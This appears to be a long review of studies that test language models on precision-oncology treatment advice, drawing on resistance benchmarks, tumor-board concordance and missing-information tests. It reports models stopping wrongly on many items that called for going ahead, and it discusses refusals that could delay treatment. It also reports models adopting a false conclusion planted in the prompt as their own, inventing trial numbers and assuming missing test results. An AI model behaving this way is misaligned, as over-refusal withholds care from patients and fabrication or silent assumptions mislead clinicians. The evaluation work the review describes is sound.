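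Ashrafi and Daneshjou then looked at cases on which two databases agree, namely the 41 CIViC resistance cases that OncoKB confirms. On these, o4-mini endorsed no drug at all, and GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash endorsed one each, which is 2.4%. The other models did much worse:

| Model | Endorsed, of 41 agreed resistance cases | Strongly recommended |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | 12 | 10 |
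| GPT-4o | 17 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19 | 16 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39 | 11 |

This is the best evidence that some models use the specific alteration, since they rejected nearly all of these drugs while endorsing more than 80% of the controls. However, one error in 41 cases is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 13%, and the 41 cases involve only eight genes. Two databases are also most likely to agree on well-studied alterations, which appear most often in training text, so the cases where they agree have the most reliable answers but are probably also the easiest.

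Results by evidence level fit this explanation. On CIViC's level B cases, Claude Opus 5 endorsed controls 60 percentage points more often than resistance cases. The gap shrank to 51 points at level C and 21 at level D. For GPT-4o-mini, it fell from 44 points to 10 and then 3. The models may have learned less about poorly studied alterations, or the lower-level entries may be less reliable, and the study cannot separate the two.

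Ashrafi and Daneshjou doubt that the models were simply discounting weak evidence, because the models still endorsed drugs whose supporting evidence was just as weak. An oncologist might do the same, though, if the drug usually works for tumors with changes in that gene and the only sign of resistance is one experiment in cells.

### Telling a model what it concluded

In a separate request, Ashrafi and Daneshjou asked seven of the models directly whether each alteration in CIViC's resistance cases causes resistance to the drug. The models answered yes in 63.5% to 88.5% of cases, depending on the model. GPT-4o-mini answered yes most often but still endorsed the drug in 78.3% of those cases. Claude Opus 5 endorsed the drug in only 9.9% of the cases where it answered yes.

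The direct question can't show whether GPT-4o-mini knew about the resistance and failed to use that knowledge, because the researchers asked it only about resistance cases, where "yes" was always the right answer. GPT-4o-mini agreed with most proposals in the main test, and a model that tends to agree would have done well on this question without knowing about the resistance. Asking the same question about the controls would have shown whether it could distinguish them from the resistance cases.

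In the next experiment, the prompt quoted each model's earlier conclusion and asked for a recommendation that took it into account. Where that conclusion was that the alteration causes resistance, endorsement fell to between 0% and 3.5%. Adding this reminder to the prompt looks like an easy fix.

Ashrafi and Daneshjou then repeated the experiment with a false reminder. In the cases where a model had said "yes, confers resistance", the prompt told it that it had concluded the opposite:

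| Model | Endorsed with no reminder | With its real conclusion | With the false conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 9.1% | 3.5% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.9% | 2.6% | 17.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.7% | 0.4% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.6% | 2.1% | 84.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.6% | 2.4% | 77.0% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 0.9% | 95.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.3% | 0.0% | 94.6% |

The false reminder raised the share of strong recommendations from 6.3% to 55.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 18.7% to 66.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only from 2.6% to 3.9% for Claude Opus 5. The reminder ended with an instruction to base any change of mind on the evidence for the specific alteration. That instruction did not cause these shifts, since average endorsement moved by less than one point when the researchers used it without a conclusion.

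So the true reminder worked mostly because the models followed whatever conclusion the prompt presented as their own. This matters for agents, which pass results from one step to the next. If an early step wrongly records an alteration as harmless, a later step may well build on the mistake. Ashrafi and Daneshjou did not test whether models defer as readily to someone else's conclusion, such as one a colleague noted in the patient's record.

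### Giving the model the right evidence

The most encouraging result for hospitals came when Ashrafi and Daneshjou added CIViC's statement about the alteration to the prompt, as if a search had found it. The rate of strong recommendations for drugs that should fail dropped from as high as 22.8% to between 0.3% and 3.5% for all seven models. Six of the seven also endorsed more of the drugs that should work, so the models had not simply become more cautious.

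GPT-4o-mini gained the most from the evidence. Its matched difference rose from 5.3 points to 74.1, which was higher than any other model's with or without the evidence. Claude Opus 5's rose from 39.7 to 59.9. Even with supporting evidence, Opus endorsed only 76.8% of the controls, while GPT-4o-mini endorsed 98.8%. Some of those controls had only laboratory support, so Opus's caution may have been reasonable.

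The models still endorsed 6.1% to 23.1% of the drugs that would fail according to the supplied statement. Most of these answers were "consider", which a doctor could defend when the evidence of resistance is weak, for example in a clinical trial.

This experiment shows the best case for a system that looks things up, because the researchers gave the model the statement they scored it against. A real system would have to find that statement and might find the wrong one. To test the effect of such an error, they supplied a statement that a different alteration in the same gene makes tumors respond to a drug. Most models were not misled. GPT-4o's endorsement rate fell from 54.2% to 44.6%, while the correct statement lowered it to 17.6%. But Claude Haiku 4.5's rate rose from 44.6% to 52.6%, so it seems to have treated evidence about one alteration as evidence about another. The wrong statement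 was not always about the proposed drug, and one that was might have misled more models.

### How much weight the study can bear

The matched difference is exploratory, because Ashrafi and Daneshjou defined it after seeing the results of the test they had planned. The planned test is in one way closer to the question, because it compared cases with the same gene *and* the same drug, so a model that only repeats familiar pairs could not do well on it. Its main measure, the rate of strong recommendations, was significantly lower for resistance cases in only three of nine models: Claude Opus 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. On endorsement, a secondary measure, the gap was significant in five of the nine, and Claude Opus 5's was about 43 points. The test covered only 14 genes, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. Claude Opus 5's result is the most solid, since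 it held up on every measure.

Individual answers were less stable than the averages. The researchers asked four models each question three times, with some randomness allowed. Depending on the model, all three answers agreed on whether to endorse the drug in only 75.6% to 88.8% of the resistance cases. A clinician who asked GPT-4o about one such patient three times would have about a one in four chance of getting conflicting advice.

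Some of the vignettes pair a drug with a cancer that nobody treats with it, so a model can reject the drug without considering the alteration. A drug can also be right for a patient for reasons unrelated to the alteration. Gharaybeh and Al-Sukhun treated a young man with papillary kidney cancer whose commercial report suggested pazopanib because of a weak link to one of his tumor's genes. They rejected that reasoning but prescribed pazopanib anyway, because trials in his type of cancer supported it, and his tumor shrank and stayed under control for more than 36 months. A model asked whether his alterations supported pazopanib should have said no, even though the drug was a good choice.

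Models newer than the ten tested are now available. GPT-5 did much better than the GPT-4 models, so current models probably discriminate better still, but the study cannot show how much better they do on rare alterations.

### What would settle the question

Four models each made at most one mistake on the 41 agreed cases, which supports using models as a source of treatment knowledge. That support is weakest for poorly studied alterations. The evidence experiment favors curated sources, because a weak model given the right entry did better than a stronger model relying on its own knowledge. The almanac similarly improved the answers of Jun's system. But a model connected to a database would also repeat a misread entry, such as the false one about ponatinib.

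The results also support setting requirements before choosing a model, because the best model depends on which mistake a hospital most wants to avoid. A requirement that limits only wrong endorsements would also reward a model that is too strict or too crude. In *OpenMTB-Audit* (Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a test on 500 invented lung cancer cases, GPT-4o-mini with retrieval approved none of the unsupported treatments, but it failed to recognize any of the 60 treatments that had good support and needed an oncologist's review.

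A better test would use pairs of patients who differ only in the alteration. For example, a tester could ask the model about imatinib for two leukemia patients, one with T315I and one without it. A model that repeats the familiar pairing of imatinib with leukemia would give the same answer for both, while a model that uses the alteration would recommend the drug only for the patient without T315I.

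Oncologists would settle the correct answers in advance, and a second group would answer the same questions to provide a human error rate for comparison. The researchers would include the treatment history, test current models both alone and with a search that has to find the evidence itself, and choose the main measure before they begin. They would also need many rare alterations. To show with 95% confidence that a model strongly recommends a drug that should fail, and does so in fewer than 1% of such cases, they would need about 300 cases with no such errors.

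## What agreement with tumor boards shows

Researchers usually compare a model's recommendation with a tumor board's, because a database entry can show whether the model was right to reject a drug but not which of several reasonable treatments a particular patient should get. They report the concordance, which is the share of cases in which the model and the board agree. How well concordance measures the quality of a model's recommendations depends on whether the board's decision can count as the right answer.

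Most of these comparisons involve ordinary tumor boards, which choose among surgery, radiotherapy and drugs. *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0*, a 2026 review, treats molecular boards separately because they mainly match patients with targeted drugs or trials. (An MDT, or multidisciplinary team, is a tumor board.) Konzmann and colleagues reviewed 31 studies published between January 2023 and November 2025, covering 3,845 cases. Only two concerned molecular boards.

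### Choices that depend on the tumor's genes

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Decision Support in Personalized Oncology* (Benary, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested four models of the time (BioMed LM, Perplexity, ChatGPT and Galactica) on ten fictional patients with 59 alterations, most of them outside current guidelines. One physician from the molecular board at the Charité hospital in Berlin listed treatment options for each patient as the reference. The models reached F1 scores between 0.04 and 0.19 against these lists. Keeping only the options that at least two models had proposed raised the score to 0.29.

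Board members then compared the physician's list with two lists compiled from the models' answers, without being told which was which. They preferred the physician's list in 37 of 43 answers. But they correctly guessed, with high confidence, which lists came from AI, so the masking did little to prevent their opinion of AI from affecting the result. They also had good reason to prefer the physician's list, since 27 of the 85 trial numbers ChatGPT supplied did not exist.

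Two options that the board members found useful came only from the models. One was to block male hormones in a patient with salivary duct carcinoma and alterations in HRAS and PIK3CA, because tumors with both alterations usually have the receptor for these hormones. The physician had not suggested it because the case included no test for the receptor. The F1 score counted both options as errors because they were not on the reference list.

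Benary and colleagues also report that established precision oncology databases had only slightly higher F1 scores than the models. A low F1 against one physician's list is therefore weak evidence that the answers were bad. GPT-4, which they tested afterwards, had an F1 of 0.26 and invented only one of its 17 trial numbers.

Schmutz and colleagues tested ChatGPT 4.0 on 20 consecutive real cases from the molecular tumor board in Augsburg. The cases dated from summer 2021, just before the model's training data ended. The model received the diagnosis, the alterations and the earlier treatments, and answered each case three times. It proposed a median of three treatments per patient, while the board proposed one.

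Two reviewers rated both sets of recommendations, and the methods section does not mention hiding the source from them. The score was

correct recommendations / (correct + incorrect recommendations + 1)

The model's median score was 0.67 and the board's was 0.75, which was not a significant difference. But the formula gives longer lists an advantage. A board that makes one correct recommendation scores 1/2, or 0.5, while a model that makes four correct recommendations and one wrong one scores 4/6, or about 0.67. Like F1, the score does not account for how much harm a wrong recommendation could do, so Schmutz and colleagues propose weighting errors by severity in future studies.

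The model also relied on weaker evidence than the board did. One reviewer judged that an average of 15% of its treatments per case had only the two weakest grades of support, and the other reviewer put the figure at 6%. The board recommended almost no such treatments. The model suggested them most often for patients with many alterations and few approved targeted drugs. For one of these patients, who had glioblastoma, a brain tumor, the board recommended no treatment and the model recommended several.

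In one published answer, ChatGPT suggested EGFR inhibitors such as cetuximab for a patient with rectal cancer and the alteration EGFR E758K, but the article it cited in support describes an EGFR alteration that makes colorectal cancer resistant to cetuximab. The model's three answers agreed more closely on this case than on any other, so repeating the question would not have exposed the mistake.

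Preparation took a median of 15.2 minutes with ChatGPT and 34.7 minutes for the oncologists. The ChatGPT time ended with its final answer, so it excludes checking citations like the one on cetuximab. Schmutz and colleagues later repeated four of the cases with GPT-4o. The average score rose from 0.5 with the August 2024 version to 0.88 with the August 2025 version, but this large improvement is based on four cases that the researchers picked.

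Berman and colleagues tested a small Llama 2 model on real cases from Tübingen, and a clinician judged whether each answer matched the board's, was a plausible alternative, or was off-base. When software wrote the queries, 32% of answers matched and 16% were plausible alternatives. When a clinician wrote them, 25% matched and 37.5% were plausible alternatives, so concordance fell while the share of acceptable answers rose from 48% to 62.5%. *AI-enhanced oncology MDT 2.0* credits this system with high sensitivity compared with the board, but these figures do not support that claim.

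*Precision oncology meets Generative AI* (Dehdab, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) reports the best results on a treatment choice that depends on genes. It tested ChatGPT-5 and Qwen3, an open model, on the cases of 99 patients with gastrointestinal stromal tumors, rare tumors of the digestive tract whose response to imatinib depends on the mutation. The models read the original referral letters in late 2025 without searching the web, and two blinded specialists scored how well the answers agreed with the tumor board's decisions. ChatGPT-5 earned 90% of the possible points and Qwen3 88%. On the choice of drug, ChatGPT-5 earned 94% and Qwen3 99%.

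This result is encouraging, but guidelines for these tumors state how the mutation affects treatment, which is seldom true of the rare alterations that reach a molecular board. The prompt also included an instruction to extract the tumor's predicted sensitivity to imatinib from the letter. If a doctor had already written that prediction in the letter, the model could copy it without interpreting the mutation.

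### Ordinary tumor boards and GPT-5

*Evaluating Large Reasoning Models Versus Human Multidisciplinary Teams in Lung Cancer Decision-Making* (2026) reports the result most favorable to models, from 100 consecutive lung cancer cases at a hospital in Split, Croatia. GPT-5-Thinking and the open model DeepSeek-v3-r1 received the same reports as the hospital's tumor board. Two lung oncologists from other hospitals graded all the unlabeled recommendations from 1 to 5. In the first 50 cases, GPT-5-Thinking averaged 4.90 and the board 4.14. In the other 50, when the board knew about the comparison, the averages were 4.79 and 4.34.

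However, the two averages measure different things, because the model's score is the mean of three grades (for further scans, further tissue tests and treatment), while the board received a single overall grade. On treatment alone, GPT-5-Thinking averaged 4.46 in the second half, barely above the board's 4.34. The two graders also gave the board's decisions the same grade in only 31% of cases. Their averages for the board were 4.26 and 3.30, although the confidence interval printed beside the second figure does not fit it. The graders may therefore have differed from each other by as much as the model differed from the board.

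The models also wrote full answers with fixed headings, and the researchers suggest that this checklist style may earn higher grades. As in Benary's study, graders may have been able to tell which answers came from the models even with the labels removed.

The averages do not show a few serious errors. GPT-5-Thinking scored 2 or lower on treatment or usefulness in 3 of the 100 cases, and DeepSeek did so in 16. In one of these cases, a model recommended immunotherapy for a patient with an aortic aneurysm without discussing the risk to the aorta. Most of the decisions involved ordinary care covered by guidelines. Doctors had tested 41 patients for EGFR alterations and 9 for ALK alterations.

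In *Feasibility and Concordance of a Large Language Model (ChatGPT-5)*, Asoglu, Kose and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion from 242 gynecologic cancer cases in Adana, Turkey. Two blinded oncologists gave the board's recommendations about 94% of the possible points and ChatGPT-5's between 89% and 90%. Both worked at the board's hospital, while the graders of the Croatian board came from elsewhere. Raters may prefer their own hospital's habits, so the two studies do not show whether GPT-5 is better or worse than tumor boards in general.

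The results for precision oncology were weaker. ChatGPT-5 scored 86.8% for the 68 patients who needed genetic testing and 90.6% for the others. For the 52 patients who were candidates for new drugs or immunotherapy, it scored 85.6%, compared with 90.8% for the rest. In some cases it did not recommend testing for inherited BRCA alterations.

Asoglu and colleagues also entered each case three times on the same day. ChatGPT-5 gave the same core recommendation all three times for only 37% of patients, and for only 25% of the candidates for new drugs. The Croatian researchers and Dehdab and colleagues asked only once, so they could not detect this inconsistency. In Dehdab's study, ChatGPT-5 fully matched the board in 52 cases and Qwen3 in 48, but both did so in only 23, about as many as chance would produce. If the mismatches arose because some patients were harder to advise, the two models should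 have missed the same ones more often.

Newer models do not always agree more with tumor boards. *Performance of GPT-based large language models in hepatocellular carcinoma stratification* compares several OpenAI models on 106 patients with liver cancer. GPT-4 matched the board's treatment choice for 45% to 52% of patients, depending on the prompt, and o3 matched it for up to 84%. The later GPT-5.4 matched it for 70% to 73%, though the difference from o3 could be due to chance.

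The figures vary widely across studies. Konzmann and colleagues found concordance between 16% and 94% for breast cancer alone, mostly lower for older models and higher for newer ones with structured prompts. *Large language model integrations in cancer decision-making* (Hao, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) pooled seven treatment-planning studies from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 period and calculated an average accuracy of 75.5%. It estimates that about 93% of the variation between these studies reflects real differences, such as the questions and the scoring, rather than chance. The average therefore does not predict what a hospital would see with its own patients.

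### How the counting changes the result

Some of the variation comes from what researchers accept as a match. In a prospective blinded study of 106 patients in Hyderabad, India, which ESMO Daily Reporter's *Is artificial intelligence a reliable partner for multidisciplinary tumour boards?* describes, GPT-4 or GPT-5 fully agreed with the board on 54.7% of the main questions and partly agreed on another 33%. Four studies allow a lenient and a strict count of the same answers:

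| Source | Model | Lenient count | Strict count |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* | gemma-3-12b | 94% (same aim, to cure or not) | 35% (same first treatment) |
| ESMO Daily Reporter | GPT-4 or GPT-5 | 88% (full or partial match) | 55% (full match) |
| Dehdab and colleagues | ChatGPT-5 | 90% (share of possible points) | 53% (cases with every point) |
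| Berman and colleagues, clinician's queries | Llama 2 | 62.5% (same or plausible) | 25% (same) |

High agreement can also come from an uneven mix of cases. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, a 2026 study of liver, bile duct and pancreatic cancer, reports that several models agreed with the board in roughly 60% to 70% of cases. But the board chose chemotherapy in 77 of its 107 decisions. If a match means the same type of treatment, a program that always answered "chemotherapy" would have agreed with the board 72% of the time.

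Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

For the program that always answers "chemotherapy", the observed agreement and the agreement expected by chance are both 0.72, so κ is 0. Perfect agreement gives 1. Asoglu and colleagues report κ values of 0.26 and 0.33 between the board and ChatGPT-5, which they call fair agreement. They give one value for each rater, so κ here seems to compare the grades that a rater gave the two recommendations. By this measure, two different treatment plans that both earned a 5 would count as agreement.

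A model with high overall accuracy can also be wrong about every patient of one kind. Asoglu and colleagues cite a study by Mergen and colleagues in which a model's decisions on pancreatic cancer were 78.6% accurate, yet it identified none of the patients who should have had chemotherapy before surgery. Of the 31 studies that Konzmann and colleagues reviewed, only 4 systematically separated minor disagreements from clinically significant ones, only 8 reported blinding the assessors, and only 9 repeated the same question.

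### Boards that disagree with each other

A model cannot agree with every tumor board if the boards disagree with each other. In *Feasibility and outcome of reproducible clinical interpretation of high-dimensional molecular data* (2022), Rieke, de Bortoli and colleagues gave the molecular tumor boards in Heidelberg and Berlin identical data on 40 patients who had no standard treatment left. The boards' lists of treatment options overlapped by 66% on average. They agreed more often on options with clinical evidence than on those with only laboratory evidence. Only one of the 25 drug combinations they recommended appeared on both lists.

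The overlap figure can overstate agreement because it divides the number of shared options by the length of the shorter list. If one board names two treatments and the other names those two plus three more, the overlap is 100%, but the F1 is only 0.57. The boards' average F1 against each other could therefore be at most 0.66. The patients in Benary's study were different, but 0.66 is a more realistic ceiling for the models tested there than 1.

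Boards also differ on treatments that do not depend on genes. In *The sarcoma ring trial*, Roohani, Handtke and colleagues (2025) presented five cases of soft tissue sarcoma, a group of rare cancers, to the boards of 21 specialist centers in Germany and Austria. The boards mainly had to choose how to combine surgery, radiotherapy and chemotherapy. In the typical case, only a third of the centers gave the most common answer, and in one case three of the 21 did.

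Li, Kalisa and colleagues (2025), in *The imitation game*, then gave the same cases to Llama 3.2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1, 21 times each. The models' most common answers matched the centers' in one to three of the five cases, and Claude did best. But for the patient on whom only three centers agreed, a model that matched those three would have disagreed with the other 18. Claude gave the same answer for this patient all 21 times, and no center had given it. Some of the alternatives the models listed were potentially harmful.

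### Matches and mismatches that mislead

A model can match a board without using the information that should decide the treatment. For example, a concordance study with no T315I patients would not reveal that a model always recommends imatinib for ABL1, even though the T315I mutation causes resistance to the drug. Dehdab and colleagues warn that agreement does not prove good reasoning and that disagreement does not prove failure.

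Some disagreements favor the model. In Hyderabad, the assessors preferred the AI's recommendation for about 21 of the 35 patients with a partial match and the board's for about 14, a difference that could easily be chance. In the head and neck study, gemma-3-12b's most useful contribution was to point out a finding on a patient's scan that nobody had followed up. The board then added a follow-up examination to its recommendation.

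Other disagreements are worrying because the models in *Challenges in AI Based Tumor Board Case Summarization and Recommendations* tended to recommend more steps and more aggressive treatment than the boards did. One board judged that a patient without symptoms was unlikely to have lymphoma and unanimously chose to monitor the patient with MRI scans. The model Gemma instead described a treatment-resistant lymphoma that had spread to the brain or spinal cord. Konzmann and colleagues cite a similar bias toward treatment in borderline brain tumor cases. A concordance figure does not distinguish overtreatment from undertreatment, though they have very different consequences for the patient.

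### From a recommendation to a patient's outcome

Even a model that agreed perfectly with a tumor board would be matching recommendations that many patients never follow. In *Determinants Affecting the Clinical Implementation of a Molecularly Informed Molecular Tumor Board*, Tögel, Schubart and colleagues (2023) followed 139 patients for whom a German molecular board had recommended a treatment. Only 44 (32%) received it.

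These studies provide little evidence on whether patients live longer when they follow a board's advice. In Rieke's study, patients whose treatment both boards had recommended lived significantly longer than the rest. But the analysis included only 34 patients, and their treatments were not randomized. The boards agreed most often where the evidence was strong, so the patients who lived longer may have had tumors for which better drugs existed.

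One study that Konzmann and colleagues reviewed, by Schmidl and colleagues, analyzed survival by whether a model or a board had selected the treatment. But OpenAI's o1 tended to select early-stage patients, who live longer anyway, so the comparison cannot show that its advice was better.

### Two studies under way

BEACON, a benchmark sponsored by the public hospitals of Paris, should address several of these problems. Tundra Space's *Benchmarking Large Language Models Against Tumour Boards for Oncology Treatment Recommendations*, a registry entry last updated in October 2026, describes its design. The researchers wrote 100 synthetic cases, 20 each for breast, lung, urological, digestive and gynecological cancers. Two independent boards per cancer site and six models receive the same information. The models are GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Muse Spark 1.3, Mistral Large 3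 and Kimi K3, and each answers every case five times.

Software then compares the recommendations in five areas: the aim of treatment, surgery, radiotherapy, drug treatment, and further tests, including biomarkers. Two recommendations score 2 in an area if they select the same options, 1 if they share only some, and 0 if they share none. The researchers calculate this score for each model against each board, and for the two boards against each other.

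BEACON's most important improvement on earlier studies is that it scores the boards against each other. The Hyderabad study reported an average of 1.42 on a similar scale from 0 to 2, but we can't judge whether that is good without knowing how two boards would score against each other. If they also scored about 1.4, the model would agree with a board as closely as another board does. BEACON also classifies areas in which the boards differ as "equipoise", meaning that there may be more than one defensible choice, and analyzes them separately. An independent panel judges every disagreement without knowing the source of each recommendation. The share of recommendations that could seriously harm a patient is a main result alongside agreement.

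A model that selects many options will still usually share at least one with a board and so avoid a score of 0. All the listed hospitals are in or next to Paris, so their boards may agree with each other more than boards elsewhere would. The models can't search or use tools, although much of the case for using them depends on retrieval. Some of the models already have newer versions, and the study isn't due to end until March 2027. Because the cases are synthetic, there are no patient outcomes to follow.

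The other study, NCT07504367, tests whether an LLM helps doctors write tumor board reports. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Large Language Models Assist in Tumor MDT*, researchers at Sun Yat-sen University in China are randomly assigning junior doctors to use either an LLM or ordinary sources such as Google, articles and textbooks. The doctors have three to five years of experience, and the reports concern 20 patients with breast, lung, liver, stomach or colorectal cancer. Three experts will score the reports, and the researchers will compare how efficiently the two groups work. The description mentions 40 doctors, but the enrollment field lists 60. Tundra Space's *Large Language Models Assist in Tumor MDT* gives December 31, 2026 as the completion date.

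The trial assigns the model at random, so a difference between the groups could be attributed to the model, which no concordance study allows. But with only 20 patients, the trial will probably include few or no rare alterations. The registry entry does not name the model, so other hospitals cannot yet tell whether the result would apply to the one they use. A higher score for the reports would also not show whether the doctors noticed the model's mistakes or whether any patient would have received a better treatment.

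## Do models stop when information is missing?

Suppose the referral letter for the lung cancer patient with EGFR L858R doesn't mention earlier treatment. Osimertinib is a poor choice if the cancer has already progressed on it, so a model should not recommend the drug yet. It should ask what the patient has taken, or pass the case to a clinician if nobody can find out.

A model can also refuse too often. Suppose the letter gives the stage, performance status and treatment history, but not whether the cancer has spread to the brain. In OpenMTB-Audit, the test on invented lung cancer cases, Ashrafi and colleagues treat this as a detail that refines a recommendation but is not always needed to make one. A model that refused to answer without it could delay treatment unnecessarily.

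### When a missing fact matters

Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026), in *ClinDet-Bench*, give an exact rule for telling these cases apart, using medical scores that add up points. One of them, CHADS₂, estimates stroke risk in people with an irregular heartbeat called atrial fibrillation. An earlier stroke counts two points. Heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more count one each, and a total of two means high risk. Let S_min be the total if every missing item counts zero, S_max the total if every missing item counts in full, and T the threshold. A doctor can decide without the missing facts if

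S_min ≥ T or S_max < T

A patient who has had a stroke is at high risk even if other information is missing. A patient whose only known risk factor is high blood pressure, and whose diabetes status is unknown, could score one point or two, so the doctor has to ask about diabetes.

The same reasoning applies to the lung cancer patient, although there is no score to add up. The recommended drug depends on which treatments the patient has already had, so the model should stop.

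Watanabe and colleagues gave eight models 94 cases of this kind, leaving out any score that a model could not explain correctly. With complete information, the models were almost always right. When the missing facts left the answer open, GPT-5.2 with a plain prompt recognized this in only 11% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.5 in 57%. A physician examined 125 wrong answers that the models gave when told to reason step by step. In 102 of them, the model had filled in a plausible value for the missing fact. For the lung cancer patient, that would mean assuming, without saying so, that there had been no earlier treatment.

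### The Oncology Decision Boundary Benchmark

The largest cancer-specific test is in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026). Its Oncology Decision Boundary Benchmark has 2,005 decision points, 1,586 from NCCN guidelines and 419 from published case reports on colorectal cancer. Nine models answered all of them without searching or using tools.

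| Type of question | What the model must do | Items | No model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel options | Choose between treatments the guideline allows | 920 | 21.7% |
| Missing information | Ask for the fact the decision depends on | 348 | 47.4% |
| Handoff | Send the patient to another section of the guideline | 136 | 77.2% |
| Routing | Pick the right pathway before going further | 110 | 64.5% |
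| Unresolved evidence | Ask for the evidence that separates two pathways | 69 | 34.8% |
| Single path | Take the only supported path | 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Colorectal cases | Recommend drugs for a patient in a case report | 419 | 66.4% |

A fixed program scores each answer as "correct", "partial" or "incorrect", so the same answer always gets the same verdict. It first checks whether the model made the same choice as the reference answer to stop or go ahead. If the reference answer stops, the program compares the facts the model asked for with a list, allowing for synonyms. If the reference answer goes ahead, the program measures the word overlap between the model's next step and the reference text, using a threshold of 0.35. For the colorectal cases, it compares lists of drugs.

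On 845 items (42.1%), no model was correct. That share was 35.7% for the guideline items and 66.4% for the colorectal cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best on the guideline items, with 37.2% correct.

The models also differed in how readily they acted. Zhang and colleagues counted it as an unsafe commitment when a model acted but the reference answer was to stop, or when it chose a treatment before confirming that the patient qualified for it. GPT-5.5 did this on 20.6% of guideline items and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on 20.9%, compared with 4.2% to 7.7% for the other seven models.

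The results don't show that the seven cautious models know better when to stop. About 84% of the guideline items expect a request for more information, so a program that always asked for more would never make an unsafe commitment. The cautious models came fairly close to this, going ahead on only 5% to 9% of items. About 16% called for going ahead, so these models must have stopped wrongly on at least four in ten of those items. If the rates of commitment and unsafe commitment both refer to the guideline items, about half or more of the cautious models' commitments were unsafe, compared with about three quarters for GPT-5.5 and a little under two thirds for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

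A model also had to do more than stop to be marked correct. On the missing-information items, the best model (Claude Sonnet 4.6) was correct only 24.1% of the time. Replying "more information needed" for the lung cancer patient, without mentioning earlier treatment, does not help the doctor much.

### How firm is the 42%?

Zhang and colleagues interpret the 42.1% as a boundary shared by this whole generation of models. I would give the figure less weight, for reasons that differ between the two parts of the benchmark.

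The colorectal figure is the weaker one. The reference answer for each case is the treatment that the patient's doctor actually gave, and journals tend to publish unusual cases. Zhang and colleagues state that a wrong answer means the model did not reproduce that doctor's decision, which may differ from what the guideline recommends. Even a switch between the closely related drugs capecitabine and 5-FU counts as wrong under the strict comparison. Given how often tumor boards disagree, 66.4% is weak evidence of how many patients would have received bad advice.

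The guideline items have a clearer standard, but an LLM (Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro) helped turn the guidelines into questions. Two oncologists reviewed the reference answers for 80 of the 845 unsolved items. Both judged the answer wrong in only 2 items, and both could trace it to the guideline in 76. This is good evidence that the LLM did not produce nonsense. However, colorectal cases make up a third of the unsolved items but only 3 of the 80 reviewed.

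Scoring by word overlap is a bigger worry. Two other oncologists checked a sample of the program's verdicts and agreed with 93.1% of them. Their disagreements with the program were over whether an answer was "partial" or "correct", which decides whether an item counts as solved. One oncologist accepted 97.3% of the "partial" verdicts and the other 91.0%. An item is unsolved only if all nine models miss it, so one overly strict verdict can wrongly leave it counted as unsolved. On 481 of the unsolved items, all nine models got "partial". If each of those verdicts had an independent 2.7% to 9% chance of deserving "correct", between 22% and 57% of the 481 items would have at least one correct answer. The real share must be lower, because the answers to these items had very little in common with the reference (an average content score of 0.09 out of 1).

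The 920 parallel-option items are also ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues describe them as choices between permitted treatments, such as the chemotherapy combinations FOLFOX and CAPOX after surgery for colon cancer, but count them among the items where the model should ask before acting. An oncologist might reasonably answer "either, depending on what the patient tolerates".

The difference in unsafe commitments is more solid than the 42.1%, since it depends mainly on whether a model stopped or went ahead.

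### What models leave unasked

A model that answers a question in a single turn cannot ask for missing information. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models in a setting where they could. A hematologist wrote 20 difficult cases of blood disease, mostly cancers that had returned or resisted treatment. In each of three rounds, the model could request one piece of information per turn until it committed to a diagnosis and a treatment plan.

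| Round | What the model could newly obtain | Average requests | Share of available data obtained | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Outpatient visit | Basic blood tests, bedside imaging | 7.5 | 57% | 58.0% |
| 2. Hospital workup | Biopsies, further imaging | 4.2 | 57% | 55.1% |
| 3. Final characterization | Molecular results, detailed treatment history | 1.8 | 26% | 51.2% |

The models asked least in the only round where they could get the facts that matter most in precision oncology. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall accuracy, 68.1%, and the average was 56.3%.

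In one transcript, GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model, had to choose treatment for a 32-year-old woman with an aggressive lymphoma. It noted that it needed a test for rearrangements of the genes MYC and BCL2, which would call for more intensive treatment. It never requested the test, assumed a negative result, and chose the standard chemotherapy, but the patient had both rearrangements. Watanabe and colleagues found the same mistake in most of the wrong answers in their study.

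Models that obtained more of the available data were more accurate overall (a correlation of 0.69), and Braitsch and colleagues conclude that the main problem is a failure to seek information, more than a lack of knowledge. The correlation doesn't prove this, because stronger models may both request more data and give better answers from the same data. GPT-5 Mini made only one request per case in the final round, yet it had the highest treatment score of all 32 models, 70.7%. However, five copies of GPT-5 Mini also graded the answers, so the grading may have favored its style.

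The drop to 26% may also overstate the problem. Some of the data that models did not request may not have mattered to the decision. About 15% of all requests were for results that were not yet available, so a model may have requested a molecular test in the first round, been told the result was unavailable, and not requested it again. The benchmark also ended a case after too many invalid requests. The study did not test oncologists on the same interface, which would have shown how much of the decline comes from the setup.

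### Judging someone else's recommendation

OpenMTB-Audit gives the model an easier task, which is to sort a drug already proposed for a lung cancer patient into one of four categories. "Supported" means the drug fits the alteration and the cancer, and no important fact is missing. "Partially supported" means the drug fits, but something about the patient, such as poor performance status or extensive earlier treatment, calls for an oncologist's review. "Unsupported" means the evidence does not back the drug, and "insufficient information" means it is not yet possible to judge the proposal.

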